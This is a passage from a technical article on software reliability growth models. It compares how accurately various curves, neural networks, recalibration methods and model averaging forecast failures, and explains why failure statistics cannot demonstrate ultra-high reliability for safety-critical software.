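The logarithmic curve did best, but its forecasts were still wrong by about two thirds on average. The average signed error can mislead because overestimates and underestimates cancel. For the Weibull curve, they cancelled almost exactly, even though its forecasts were usually far off.

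Some of the logarithmic forecasts were good. Halfway through System 1's running time, the program had failed 104 times and would fail 32 more times. The curve predicted about 26. Halfway through Musa's System 17, however, the forecast was more than double the true number. Earlier in that record, after 24 failures and with 14 still to come, it had predicted 56.

The forecasts improved slowly as the records grew. The logarithmic curve's average error was 91% after a tenth of the running time and 40% after nine tenths. The 40% figure makes the later forecasts look worse than they were, because by then many records had only one or two failures left. On 18 of the 20 records, the forecast was within three failures of the true number. The worst forecast missed about 15 of the last 25 failures.

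Percentage errors also favour curves that predict too few failures, because a forecast can be too high by any amount but never more than 100% too low. Keiller and Miller point out that this makes the exponential curve look better and the power law look worse, even though underestimating failures is probably the more serious mistake. They suggest treating forecasts of half and twice the true number as equally large errors. They also warn that the ranking depends on their 20 records. Other researchers had seen power-law patterns in large operating systems, so the power law might do well there despite doing worst here.

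Keiller and Miller also tested whether an analyst could improve the forecasts by choosing a curve separately for each program. They built eight "super models", each of which selected one of the six curves at every stopping point. Two selected the curve that fitted the record best, by maximum likelihood or by distance from the observed counts. Three selected the curve that had best predicted earlier inter-failure times. The other three calculated the same prediction scores, but used the current fitted curve to "predict" times that had already been used to fit it.

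The best super model had an average error of 76%, and the others had between 78% and 96%. All of them were less accurate than always using the logarithmic curve, which had an average error of 65%, or always using the exponential curve, which had 71%. Selecting by past predictions was not clearly better than selecting by fit.

This result weakens the case for Abdel-Ghaly's advice but does not refute it. The past-prediction scores concerned only the next failure, while the forecasts ran to the end of the record, so the scores may have been little help in choosing between the curves. The comparison also left out Littlewood–Verrall, because all six candidates were non-homogeneous Poisson processes.

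Sofer and Miller tried to avoid choosing a curve. Their method, described in the same Miller collection, assumes only that the failure rate falls at a gradually slowing pace, with similar conditions on how the slowing changes. It finds the sequence of rates closest to the data that satisfies these conditions. For the future, it gives the highest and lowest paths the rate could follow under the same conditions. In simulations, it often estimated the current failure rate with less bias than the standard curves. Chan also found it more robust in tests on real records, though those tests concerned the time to the next failure.

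### Why a good fit is not enough

Many later studies report how well a curve fits the cumulative number of failures, usually with R², the proportion of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. A perfect fit has an R² of 1. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetro', 2013) counts any value above 0.90 as a good fit.

This standard is easy to meet, because any rising curve tends to follow a rising total. After each tenth of its running time, System 1 had failed 49, 74, 85, 93, 104, 114, 122, 128, 132 and 136 times. A straight line fitted to these ten points has an R² of about 0.95, even though it implies a constant failure rate and therefore no reliability growth. The line predicts nine failures in the next period of the same length, although the last tenth contained only four.

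Ullah and colleagues also tested prediction separately. They compared eight models, including the logarithmic and Goel–Okumoto models and several S-shaped curves. An S-shaped curve rises slowly while testers are learning the program, rises faster as they gain skill, and then levels off. The abstract lists fifty data sets, but the paper describes 38: 22 from system tests, ten from field use and six from open-source projects.

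The prediction test fitted each model to the first two thirds of the data and compared its forecasts with the final third. A forecast counted as good if its average deviation was below 10% and its error at the end of the record was within 10% of the total number of defects. The logarithmic, Goel–Okumoto and inflection S-shaped models predicted best on the industrial data sets, while the Gompertz and Yamada exponential models predicted best on the open-source ones. Judged on fit and prediction together, the logarithmic and inflection S-shaped models were the best on industrial data, but they performed well on only slightly more than half of the data sets.

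The 10% limit is lenient because the total includes all the failures that occurred before the forecast. After 70% of its running time, System 1 had failed 122 times, and 14 more failures were still to come. A forecast of seven more would have put the total at 129, about 5% below the true figure of 136, despite missing half of the remaining failures. Keiller and Miller would have counted that as a 50% error, so the two studies' percentages can't be compared directly.

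Evidence on open-source software is particularly limited. Ullah and colleagues included only six such projects, and the earlier studies they review have conflicting results. Rossi and colleagues found that the Weibull distribution was the best model for three open-source products, but Rahmani and colleagues found it was the worst of the three models they compared on five projects.

Modelers can also decide in advance what general shape the curve should have. Van Driel, Bikker and Tijink report in *System Software Reliability* (2020) that Rana and colleagues evaluated eight growth models on eleven large projects in 2014 and found that classifying the expected shape beforehand improved the predictions. This approach uses knowledge that the failure record may not contain, such as how defects arrived in similar earlier projects. Eleven projects are too few to show how widely the improvement would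 apply.

Van Driel and colleagues worked on lighting-system software that gains new features every two weeks. To handle these changes, they extended the Jelinski–Moranda model by giving each feature its own set of faults, and applied it to eight projects with about 10,000 bug reports. For one project, the model predicted 1.4 additional severe bugs over the next ten development periods, with a standard deviation of 2.6. All eight projects were still in development, and the forecasts had not yet been compared with failures in the field, so the study does not show how accurate the forecasts are.

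### Neural networks and data from other projects

A new project has few failures from which to estimate a curve, so researchers have tried to use information from older projects. Christenson carried over one parameter from earlier releases of telephone switching systems. According to Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, Xie and colleagues introduced the general idea of reusing a past project's defect discovery rate, but tested it on only one data set, which they had already chosen as similar.

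Later researchers replaced the curve with a neural network, which learns patterns from many examples without a formula for how failures occur. A network usually needs more data than one failure record contains, so researchers train it on other projects' records. San and colleagues grouped past projects by number of defects, length of observation and similarity of their histories, then trained a network on the group closest to the new project. They reported better accuracy, but their data was proprietary, so other researchers couldn't check the result. Nagaraju and colleagues used ten public records from Lyu's collection and trained on only the most relevant past project.

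Kim and colleagues avoided the shortage of real records by making artificial ones. Their method works as follows:

1. A computer chooses one of four classical models at random: Goel–Okumoto, delayed S-shaped, inflection S-shaped or generalised Goel. It gives the model random parameters and calculates a curve of cumulative defects.
2. It adds a little random noise and adjusts the curve so that the total never falls.
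3. After producing many such curves, it groups them by similarity and selects those in the same group as the new project's record.
4. It trains a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network designed for sequences, to predict the next point on these curves.
5. The trained network predicts the new project's next cumulative total. The computer then adds this prediction to the input and repeats the process to forecast further ahead.

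On 60 real data sets, the method's predictive accuracy was up to 23.3% better than that of traditional growth models and up to 32.2% better than that of cross-project networks trained on real records. These are the largest gains, so they don't show how much a typical project would benefit. If both figures come from the same comparison, the networks trained on real records did worse than the traditional models they were meant to improve on.

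Kim and colleagues found that too much artificial data could reduce accuracy, as could simply mixing artificial and real records. A user therefore has to decide how much to generate, and a poor choice could remove the benefit.

The training curves also limit what the network can learn, because they all come from classical models. The network may become better at recognising and combining familiar shapes, but the curves include no examples of the abrupt changes on which every model in Abdel-Ghaly's tests failed. The added noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1%, or 0.1 defects in a total of 100, whereas a Poisson process with an expected total of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. The artificial histories are therefore far smoother than failure records would be even if the classical models were exactly right.

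More important for reliability, the network outputs only a single cumulative total for each future period, with no measure of uncertainty. If it predicts ten more failures next month, a manager can't tell whether to plan for 9 to 11 or for 3 to 20. The forecast also doesn't give the probability of running for a certain time without failure, so the u-plot and the prequential likelihood can't be used to evaluate it.

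The comparisons by Keiller and Miller and by Ullah and colleagues have the same limitation, since they too scored only the forecast number of failures. Of the studies described here, only those in Abdel-Ghaly's line of work tested full predictive distributions on real records. A simple extension would treat each neural forecast as the mean of a Poisson distribution. A forecast of ten failures would then imply a probability of about 98% that the actual number will be from 4 to 17. An analyst could compare the network with the classical models by their likelihoods, and would soon find out if the Poisson range was too narrow.

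### The same old records

Most of this evidence comes from a small set of failure records. Musa's 1979 collection covers 16 systems, and Lyu's 1996 collection contains 44 data sets, some of them Musa's. Kim and colleagues describe a later compilation of 127 data sets, which includes records from both. They say the public data sets are often short, outdated and noisy, with missing or inconsistent entries. Companies usually keep their failure data confidential.

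Because of this reuse, two studies that agree may not be independent. Keiller and Miller note that the logarithmic model, their best performer, also came first in studies by Musa and Okumoto, who had introduced it. But Musa and his colleagues had already used 15 of Keiller and Miller's 20 records, with two modifications. Seven of Musa's records also appear in Abdel-Ghaly's thesis, so its results also overlap with Keiller and Miller's.

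Reusing well-known failure records can also make a model look better than it is, because researchers can design the model with those records in mind. Predicting each failure only from earlier ones keeps later data from influencing the estimates, but it doesn't prevent this. According to Shape of Code, the early papers typically proposed a new model and then checked how well it fitted a small data set. The problem is less serious for negative results, because if a model fails on records its designers could have studied in advance, there is little reason to expect it to do better on new ones.

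The age of the data matters less for testing a scoring method than for estimating accuracy today. A u-plot can reveal bias in predictions for a program from the 1970s just as well as for a current one. But we can't tell from the old records how accurate the models would be for software that programmers update every week, because repairs and new features change such a program at the same time. According to Kim and colleagues, Mičko and colleagues have published 88 newer records of failure times from open-source projects. These could be used to test the models on more recent software, though they include no commercial software.

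Recording errors can also affect the scores, so comparing models on data with such errors partly tests how the models respond to them. One of Abdel-Ghaly's records, SYSEN, contains many inter-failure times of zero, and all ten models had highly significant u-plot distances on it. Abdel-Ghaly suspected that some of the zeros came from programs failing again immediately after a bad repair. In another record, one very long inter-failure time greatly changed the scores of several models.

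Much of the data also comes from testing, so even a perfect forecast of the remaining test failures might not show how the program will fail in customers' use. Ullah and colleagues' study includes ten field data sets, but for these they used earlier field defects to predict later ones, so they did not check whether models fitted to test data can predict failures in use.

Shape of Code concludes that no model is yet good enough to calculate the chance of a fault in an hour of operation. Keiller and Miller were more favourable, but about a less demanding use: they thought the forecasts were accurate enough to help plan maintenance for large, moderately reliable systems. A manager deciding how many programmers to keep on a project may manage with a forecast of 26 failures when 32 occur, but an error of 65%, the average for their best curve, would make even that decision difficult.

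## Can past prediction errors be used to correct later predictions?

If a prediction system has been too optimistic for the last 60 failures, an analyst can measure the error and allow for it in the next prediction. In 1984, Littlewood and Keiller proposed a way to do this, now known as recalibration. It corrects the predictive distribution directly, so it works with any model and does not change the model's parameters.

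### From a u-plot to a correction

The method has five steps:

1. Make a series of raw predictions, each from earlier failures only.
2. After each failure, calculate u = F(t), as for a u-plot.
3. Use the u values so far to estimate a curve G, where G(p) is the proportion of them that are no larger than p.
4. For the next failure, replace the raw probability F(t) with G(F(t)).
5. After that failure, add its raw u value to the others and repeat.

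G is the u-plot, used as a conversion table. Suppose that half of the past u values were below 0.3. Events to which the system gave a 30% chance have then happened half the time, so the analyst reads 30% as 50%. If the next raw prediction is exponential with a median of 1,000 seconds, it gives a 30% chance of failure within 515 seconds, and 515 seconds becomes the corrected median. Other points on the curve correct the rest of the distribution:

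| Running time (seconds) | Raw chance of failure by then | Share of past u values at or below this level | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 515 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,322 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 3,322 | 90% | 97% | 97% |

The corrected distribution is no longer exponential. An exponential distribution with a median of 515 seconds would give only an 18% chance of failure within 152 seconds. Brocklehurst considers this change an advantage, because the prediction can then take a shape from the failure record that the model's formula does not allow.

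Each correction uses only outcomes observed before the failure being predicted, so the corrected predictions are genuine predictions, and the analyst can test them with a new u-plot, a y-plot and the prequential likelihood. If the analyst instead estimated G from the whole record and used it to correct that same record, the u-plot would be almost perfect even if the method had no value.

### Which past errors to use

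Littlewood and Keiller also considered a version that saves computation by fitting the model only once instead of at every step. The analyst fits it to all the failures so far, uses the fitted curve to "predict" those same failures, and calculates the u values from those predictions. But the resulting errors don't show how well the model predicts later failures, because the curve has already been adjusted to the times it is predicting.

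Brocklehurst compared the two versions on simulated data, where the true distribution is known. She generated 100 records of 101 inter-failure times from each of five models, including Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall, and fitted the other models to each record. She then checked whether recalibration had brought the predicted distribution for the last failure closer to the true one, judging by the median and by the largest gap between the two distributions.

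| Source of the errors | Cases | Median closer | Distribution closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive predictions | All | 70% | 61% |
| Successive predictions | Significantly biased u-plot | 91% | 89% |
| One fitted curve | All | 44% | 20% |
| One fitted curve | Significantly biased u-plot | 64% | 67% |

Significant bias appeared in 43% of the u-plots built from successive predictions but in only 5% of those built from a single fitted curve, so the fitted curve hid most of the bias. In one failure record, the fitted curve looked pessimistic on average although the actual predictions were optimistic, and the correction based on that curve made them worse.

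The errors must therefore come from the same kind of prediction as the one being corrected. This seriously restricts the correction of long-range forecasts, because a record that yields 65 predictions of the next failure contains only six non-overlapping forecasts of the next ten failures, too few to estimate a curve.

### Why the curve has to be smooth

In the simulations, recalibration usually improved the medians but improved the prequential likelihood in only 0.2% of cases. In one simulation, every recalibrated distribution from failure 40 onwards was closer to the true distribution than the raw one was, yet the prequential likelihood of the raw predictions was about 250,000 times higher.

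The cause was that Brocklehurst had drawn G by joining the steps of the u-plot with straight lines. The corrected density is the raw density multiplied by the slope of G, and that slope depends on the accidental spacing of the past u values. With 19 values, each step is 0.05 high. If two neighbouring values are 0.01 apart, the slope between them is 5, and if they are 0.2 apart, it is 0.25. The probability of failing by a given time hardly changes, but the density jumps up and down by a factor of 20. Since the prequential likelihood is a product of densities, these jumps lower it by more than the reduction in bias raises it.

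In 1986, Chan and Littlewood made the corrected densities usable by fitting the u-plot with a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces joined without corners. This barely alters the corrected probabilities. Brocklehurst reports that both Chan's thesis and a 1990 paper she wrote with Chan, Littlewood and Snell found that spline recalibration often improved predictions dramatically on real records, in likelihood as well as in u-plots. Models that had disagreed widely often gave similar predictions afterwards.

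### Results on real records

For her thesis, Brocklehurst applied spline recalibration to seven further records, some of them from four years' use of a single workstation. She used eight standard models, among them Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto, Musa–Okumoto and Littlewood–Verrall. For four of the records, the number of models with a bias significant at the 5% level was as follows:

| Record | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
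|---|---|---|
| CISI2 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| USPSCL | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| TSW | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| TUSAB | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Recalibration removed the significant bias in 17 of 29 cases. On TSW the likelihood also improved for all eight models. On TUSAB it improved in the second half of the record, where the raw predictions were most biased, but recalibration made the predictions slightly worse in parts of the first half. This fits the simulations. When the raw predictions are already good, G differs from the diagonal only by chance, so recalibration can improve them only a little and may make them slightly worse.

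### Why some of the bias survived

On USPSCL, the predictions that remained biased came from the Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models. Their raw predictions were unbiased at first and grew steadily more optimistic. G averages over the whole history, so the unbiased early predictions weakened the correction for the later ones.

The same problem would arise with the Jelinski–Moranda model on Musa's System 1 data, where its predictions became much more optimistic after failure 90. A correction based on the errors up to that point would have raised the estimated probability of failure by the uncorrected predicted median from 50% to about 56%, but 78% of the later failure times fell below their uncorrected medians.

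One remedy is to use only the most recent u values. Brocklehurst used a moving window of 20 or 30 predictions and found no significant bias left in any model on any of the seven records. However, because a short window makes G noisy, the likelihood usually became slightly worse, except where the bias had been large.

To estimate the size of this noise, suppose that the raw predictions are perfect and exponential, with a median of 1,000 seconds. With 20 past u values, chance alone will move the corrected median below about 710 or above about 1,360 seconds roughly a third of the time. With 100 values, the corresponding limits are about 860 and 1,150 seconds. In her simulations, Brocklehurst waited for 20 raw predictions before making the first correction. Each record needed 19 failures before the first raw prediction, so a program that had failed only 15 times would have no predictions to recalibrate.

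A major change to the system makes the choice of window harder. Suppose a model has made 100 predictions for one release, and then a new release changes the pattern of the model's errors. Twenty failures later, only a sixth of the u values come from the new release. A window of 30 would raise that share to two thirds. Discarding all the old values would leave only 20, with the uncertainty just described. Recalibration cannot correct for a change until the changed system has failed often enough to show the effect on the model's errors.

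Recalibration also cannot remove noise, because it adjusts every prediction with nearly the same curve, G. If a system's predicted mean alternates between double and half the true mean, its u-plot is close to the diagonal, so G hardly changes its predictions. In the real records, predicted medians that jumped after one unusually long inter-failure time still jumped after recalibration.

In the simulations, the y-plot was little help in deciding when errors are stable enough to correct. Restricting the comparison to cases with good y-plots did not raise the success rate. Brocklehurst recommends recalibrating routinely and then checking whether the corrected predictions have been better than the raw ones.

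### Averaging several models

An analyst can also use several models at once and let their errors offset one another. Lyu and Nikora (1992), in *Applying Reliability Models More Effectively*, combined the Goel–Okumoto model, which tends to be optimistic, Littlewood–Verrall, which tends to be pessimistic, and Musa–Okumoto, which can be either. They tried four combinations:

- The equal combination gives each model a weight of one third.
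- The median combination uses whichever prediction lies between the other two.
- The unequal combination gives the middle prediction a weight of four sixths and the others one sixth each.
- The dynamic combination resets the weights as testing proceeds, according to recent changes in each model's prequential likelihood.

For example, if three exponential predictions have medians of 50, 100 and 200 seconds, averaging their distributions with equal weights gives a median of about 96 seconds.

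Lyu and Nikora tested the combinations and six single models on eight records, three of Musa's and five from projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, including the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. They ranked the ten systems by likelihood, u-plot, y-plot and noise, and called a system satisfactory if its overall rank averaged fourth or better. Only combinations met this standard. On likelihood alone, three combinations met it and no single model did. The dynamic version worked best with a window of three or four observations.

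These results favour averaging, but the test was easy. Lyu and Nikora chose the three models partly because their biases tended to cancel on the records the two had already analysed. One of their four measures, noise, does not depend on the outcomes. The laboratory's data mostly used calendar time, with no record of how long the programs had run.

They also compared longer forecasts by mean squared error. After the first 152 failures of one Galileo subsystem, Littlewood–Verrall was too pessimistic about the rest of testing and the other two models were too optimistic, while the equal and dynamic combinations came closer to the actual count. For a satellite ground station in Alaska, the typical error was about 7.8 failures for both Musa–Okumoto and the dynamic combination, 8.3 for the equal combination and 10.2 for Littlewood–Verrall. Lyu and Nikora note that neither combination was ever the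 worst of the five methods. This was inevitable, because an average with fixed weights cannot have a larger mean squared error than its worst component. The more useful finding is that the combinations often came close to the best model without anyone having to know in advance which model that would be.

Averaging fails when all the models err in the same direction. On USPSCL, all six biased standard models were optimistic, so their average would have been optimistic too. Recalibration can correct a shared bias because it compares the predictions with outcomes.

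Brocklehurst combined recalibration with automatic selection. Before each failure, her "meta-predictor" picked the raw or recalibrated system with the best recent prequential likelihood. On the failure records USPSCL, TSW and TUSAB, its better versions did about as well as the best single system. On a fourth record, USROFF, they did slightly worse. Unlike Keiller and Miller's "super models", the meta-predictor selected systems for the same task it used them for, predicting the next failure.

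### Doing without a formula

Sofer and Miller's non-parametric method relies on a property that most of the standard growth models share, called complete monotonicity. The failure rate is never negative, it never rises, its fall never speeds up, and so on through all the higher derivatives, which alternate in sign:

(−1)^q × d^q r(t)/dt^q ≥ 0, for q = 0, 1, 2, …

Rates of 10, 6, 4 and 3 failures per period satisfy the condition. Their first differences are −4, −2 and −1, their second differences are +2 and +1, and their third difference is −1. Rates of 10, 9, 5 and 4 violate it because they fall faster in the second step than in the first.

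Miller had proved that the failure rate must have this property if usage is random and steady and every repair is immediate and perfect. He had also proved that almost any curve with the property can arise under these conditions, so the conditions alone give no reason to prefer one such formula over another. The assumption of perfect repair is the weak point, because if a bad repair makes the true rate rise, the method will smooth the rise away.

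Sofer and Miller divide the running time into equal periods and make a rough estimate of the failure rate in each. They then adjust these estimates by least squares to satisfy the conditions up to the third or fourth order. Higher orders make almost no difference to the answer and cause numerical trouble.

The same conditions limit future rates. After rates of 10, 6, 4 and 3, the next rate must lie between 2 and 3, because the rate cannot rise and cannot fall by more than its previous drop of 1. The rate after that must lie between 1 and 3. Sofer and Miller use the midpoint of the range as their forecast.

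They tested this on 16 kinds of simulated record, with 400 runs of each. Every record had an expected 40 failures in 100 units of time, and the task was to forecast the number of failures in the next 25 units. The table shows the average forecast for three of the 16 kinds, with the root-mean-square error in brackets as a percentage of the true expected number.

| Curve behind the data | True expected number | Exponential forecast | Logarithmic forecast | Power-law forecast | Non-parametric forecast |
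|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 3.8 | 1.4 (69%) | 2.2 (46%) | 3.9 (23%) | 4.5 (48%) |
| Logarithmic | 3.2 | 1.6 (57%) | 3.3 (26%) | 5.3 (75%) | 4.1 (62%) |
| Exponential | 1.5 | 1.5 (54%) | 3.6 (155%) | 5.6 (292%) | 2.8 (142%) |

Sofer and Miller conclude that their method usually came second to the correct curve and beat the incorrect ones. This is true for average bias, where it ranked first or second of the four in 13 of the 16 cases, but on root-mean-square error it did so in only seven. Its strength was avoiding the very large errors that a wrong curve can produce. Using whichever of the three curves fitted best gave a smaller root-mean-square error than their method did in 15 cases, though Sofer and Miller consider this comparison unfair because almost all the data came from those same curves.

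The range between the highest and lowest paths shows how one estimate of the past could continue. It does not include the uncertainty in that estimate, so it is not a confidence interval. The two paths coincided in about half of the runs. Depending on the kind of record, the range contained the true expected number in only 6% to 40% of runs.

To predict the next failure, Brocklehurst put the method's latest estimated rate into an exponential distribution and used recalibration to correct the prediction. On USPSCL, the raw predictions were significantly optimistic whether she imposed the conditions up to the first, second or third order. After recalibration, none of the three versions had a significant bias, even at the 20% level. Judged by likelihood, they were still slightly less accurate than the best of the recalibrated standard models. The second- and third-order versions fell short mostly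 because they had given a relatively low density to one very long inter-failure time. The first-order version was worse than the other two throughout the record.

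## How high a reliability can the models support?

The checks and corrections described so far all need observed failures. Near the end of the System 1 record, a forecast of the next failure covered only the next hour or so and could soon be checked against the outcome. A claim that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours can't be checked this way. If the claim is true, there will almost certainly be no failure to compare it with, so u-plots, likelihood ratios and recalibration can't be used.

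Safety engineers do face such claims. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for civil aircraft, and one failure in a trillion hours for a processor on urban trains. The aircraft limit formally excluded software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable. The aircraft limit is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

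Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can show by any available method that complex software meets such a limit. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini applied a growth model to a command and control system and estimated the mean time to the next failure at several points in its testing. The running times match those of Musa's System 1.

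| Failures so far | Running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Running time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between failures 40 and 130, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time between failures grew less than fourfold. If the same relationship continued, reaching a mean of one day between failures would take about ten years of running.

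As with the optimism of the Jelinski–Moranda model, the cause is that testers tend to find the faults with high rates first. The faults that remain can cause errors very rarely. In Adams's data on large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in about 5,000 years of execution. A year-long test would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding any particular one of them. Yet if one such fault caused a catastrophe each time it produced an error, the rate of catastrophes would be 23 times the aircraft limit.

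Repairs are a further difficulty because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to the harm one bad repair can do. For a safety-critical program, they think the only way to become confident that the last repair introduced nothing dangerous is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

### What a failure-free run can show

A program with a constant failure rate λ has a chance e^(−λT) of running for a time T without failing. To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below some limit, the run must be long enough that a program at the limit would have had at most a 1% chance of surviving it. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.01 gives

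T = ln 100/λ, or about 4.6/λ.

| Limit on failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4,600 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

One failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 6.6 billion hours. Repairing the fault would produce a new program, so strictly the test would have to start again.

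Running many copies at once saves time only if an hour on a fresh copy is as good a test as an hour on one that has been running for months. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a counter that overflows on the program's 65,536th execution and makes it fail. If each copy stopped after an hour, having executed the program only 36,000 times, no number of copies would reveal this fault.

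Large fleets can eventually accumulate enough operating time to demonstrate high reliability. The Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But this evidence came from switches already in service, so it was not available to anyone deciding whether to put the first ones into use.

A Bayesian calculation gives a similar answer. With a prior distribution that represents a kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini show that a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance of

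t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving a further time t. After 1,000 failure-free hours, that is 99.9% for the next hour, 50% for the next 1,000 hours and 0.1% for the next million. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the program must already have run for a billion.

A more confident prior would shorten the test, but then the prior does most of the work. In one of their examples, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours after a test of only 1,000, and can get it only by essentially believing in the million hours beforehand. (Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers have applied to autonomous vehicles, limits this problem by using the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor is prepared to assert.)

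### Why a growth model does not close the gap

A growth model uses the failures as well as the quiet periods, so it might seem able to reach a demanding target sooner. Whether it does depends almost entirely on the curve. In the earlier comparison of Musa's two models and the power law, all three gave the same forecast for the next failure of a program that was failing five times an hour. Extended to a target of one failure in a billion hours, they give these further running times:

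- about 223 hours under the basic model;
- about 50 billion hours under the logarithmic model;
- about 10²⁰ hours under the power law.

The first figure is so favorable because it depends on the assumption that the failure rate will keep falling exponentially through nine orders of magnitude that nobody has observed. Even if the program had run for all 223 hours without failing, the test would support a claim of only about one failure in 48 hours at 99% confidence. The Jelinski–Moranda model can produce even more optimistic estimates, and it gave a failure rate of zero for Musa's System 3.

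Butler and Finelli asked how much testing a growth model would save if its curve were exactly right. They took the six programs in Nagel and Skrivan's first study and extended each one's roughly log-linear decline in failure probability to a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. For a system that processes ten inputs a second, that is a failure probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input.

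For the first program, the line reaches the target after 23 repairs. The 23rd fault would make only about one input in 10¹⁴ fail, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across all six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. A system that already met the target would run for an estimated average of 1.14 million years before failing, so the growth model shortens the test, but not nearly enough to make it practical.

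Running inputs faster than they arrive in service shortens the testing time for some systems. If a program receives only one input a day in service and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real-time systems would benefit, since slower systems usually need more computing for each input and someone still has to check whether each output is right. The outlook is better for an emergency shutdown system that acts only a few times in its life, provided testers can imitate the emergencies realistically.

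### A bound on the long-term failure rate

Some long-range predictions don't depend on a particular growth curve. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate from how long it has run and how many faults it had at the start.

Consider a fault that causes failures at a rate r and that programmers will remove the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after a running time T is e^(−rT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

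r e^(−rT).

A fault with a high rate contributes little because it has almost certainly gone by then, and a fault with a low rate contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT)e^(−rT), which is zero when r = 1/T. At that point the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. For N faults, therefore,

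expected failure rate ≤ N/(eT).

After 10,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 hours contributes an expected 0.00000005 failures per hour. A fault that causes one once in a million hours contributes 0.000001, and the worst case is a fault that causes one once in 10,000 hours, which contributes 0.000037. A program that began with 100 faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most 0.0037 per hour, or one failure in about 270 hours, whatever the faults' individual rates.

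The derivation rests on three assumptions:

1. Removing one fault does not change the rates of the others.
2. Each fault's rate is constant, so the operational profile must be stable.
3. Programmers detect and correct every fault at its first failure.

Bishop and Bloomfield also worked out what happens when these assumptions fail. If it takes d failures to diagnose each fault, the bound is d times as high. A fault introduced by a bad repair has its own bound, which starts from the time of the repair, so the fault matters less the longer the program runs. A new mode of use can expose faults that could not have appeared in earlier running, and the failure rate may then rise above the bound until the program has spent enough time in that mode.

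N has to come from outside the failure record, for instance from the size of the program and the usual density of faults in similar code. Overestimating N only makes the bound more pessimistic, but underestimating it can make the bound false.

### Testing the bound

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several real records. The most controlled was from PODS, an experiment that ran three versions of a program side by side on inputs from a known, stable distribution. Together, the versions had 31 distinct faults. Most of the times to failure were longer than the minimum mean time implied by the bound. One was far shorter because a repair had introduced a fault, but this had little effect on later reliability.

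For System 1 they assumed 200 faults, about one and a half times the number of failures in the record. The running times in Littlewood and Strigini's table make it possible to repeat the comparison for later groups of ten failures:

| Failures | Running time beforehand (seconds) | Minimum mean time if N = 200 (seconds) | Observed average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41–50 | 6,380 | 87 | 371 |
| 61–70 | 12,560 | 171 | 363 |
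| 81–90 | 20,567 | 280 | 879 |
| 101–110 | 42,015 | 571 | 740 |
| 111–120 | 49,416 | 672 | 707 |
| 121–130 | 56,485 | 768 | 1,788 |

All six averages exceed the minimum, though one does so by only 5%. With N set at 136, the number of failures that actually occurred, the minimum for failures 111–120 would have been 988 seconds, well above the observed average of 707. An average of ten times could fall that far short by chance, but the comparison shows how strongly the result depends on the margin in N. Bishop and Bloomfield also chose this margin after the record was complete, whereas a project using the bound at release would have had to guess N.

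The third source was field data on a Brazilian telephone exchange, Tropico-R, again with N set 50% above the number of known faults. The observed mean time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but sometimes fell close to it when new sites came into service. A refined version of the bound also uses the failure rate at the start of operation. When that rate was about one failure a day, the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of three down to about one failure a year. However, the refined bound can be too optimistic if the operational profile changes.

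The simple bound is exact only if all the faults have the same rate and the program has run for a time equal to the reciprocal of that rate. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the bound is pessimistic by a factor of about four. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound for log-normally distributed rates in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

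None of this makes it practical to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Even a program known to have started with a single fault would have to run for 42,000 years before the bound on its failure rate fell to that level.

### What standards and official reviews accept

Aviation regulators long ago stopped asking for a failure rate for software. DO-178C, the 2011 guidance on developing aircraft software, grades software by the rigour of its development and states that these levels do not imply failure rates. Daniels and Tudor report that it gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data such as defect detection rates, because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence. Littlewood and Strigini quoted a very similar passage from the guidance in force two decades earlier, and objected that this approach keeps the numerical requirement but certifies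 the software on other, insufficient grounds.

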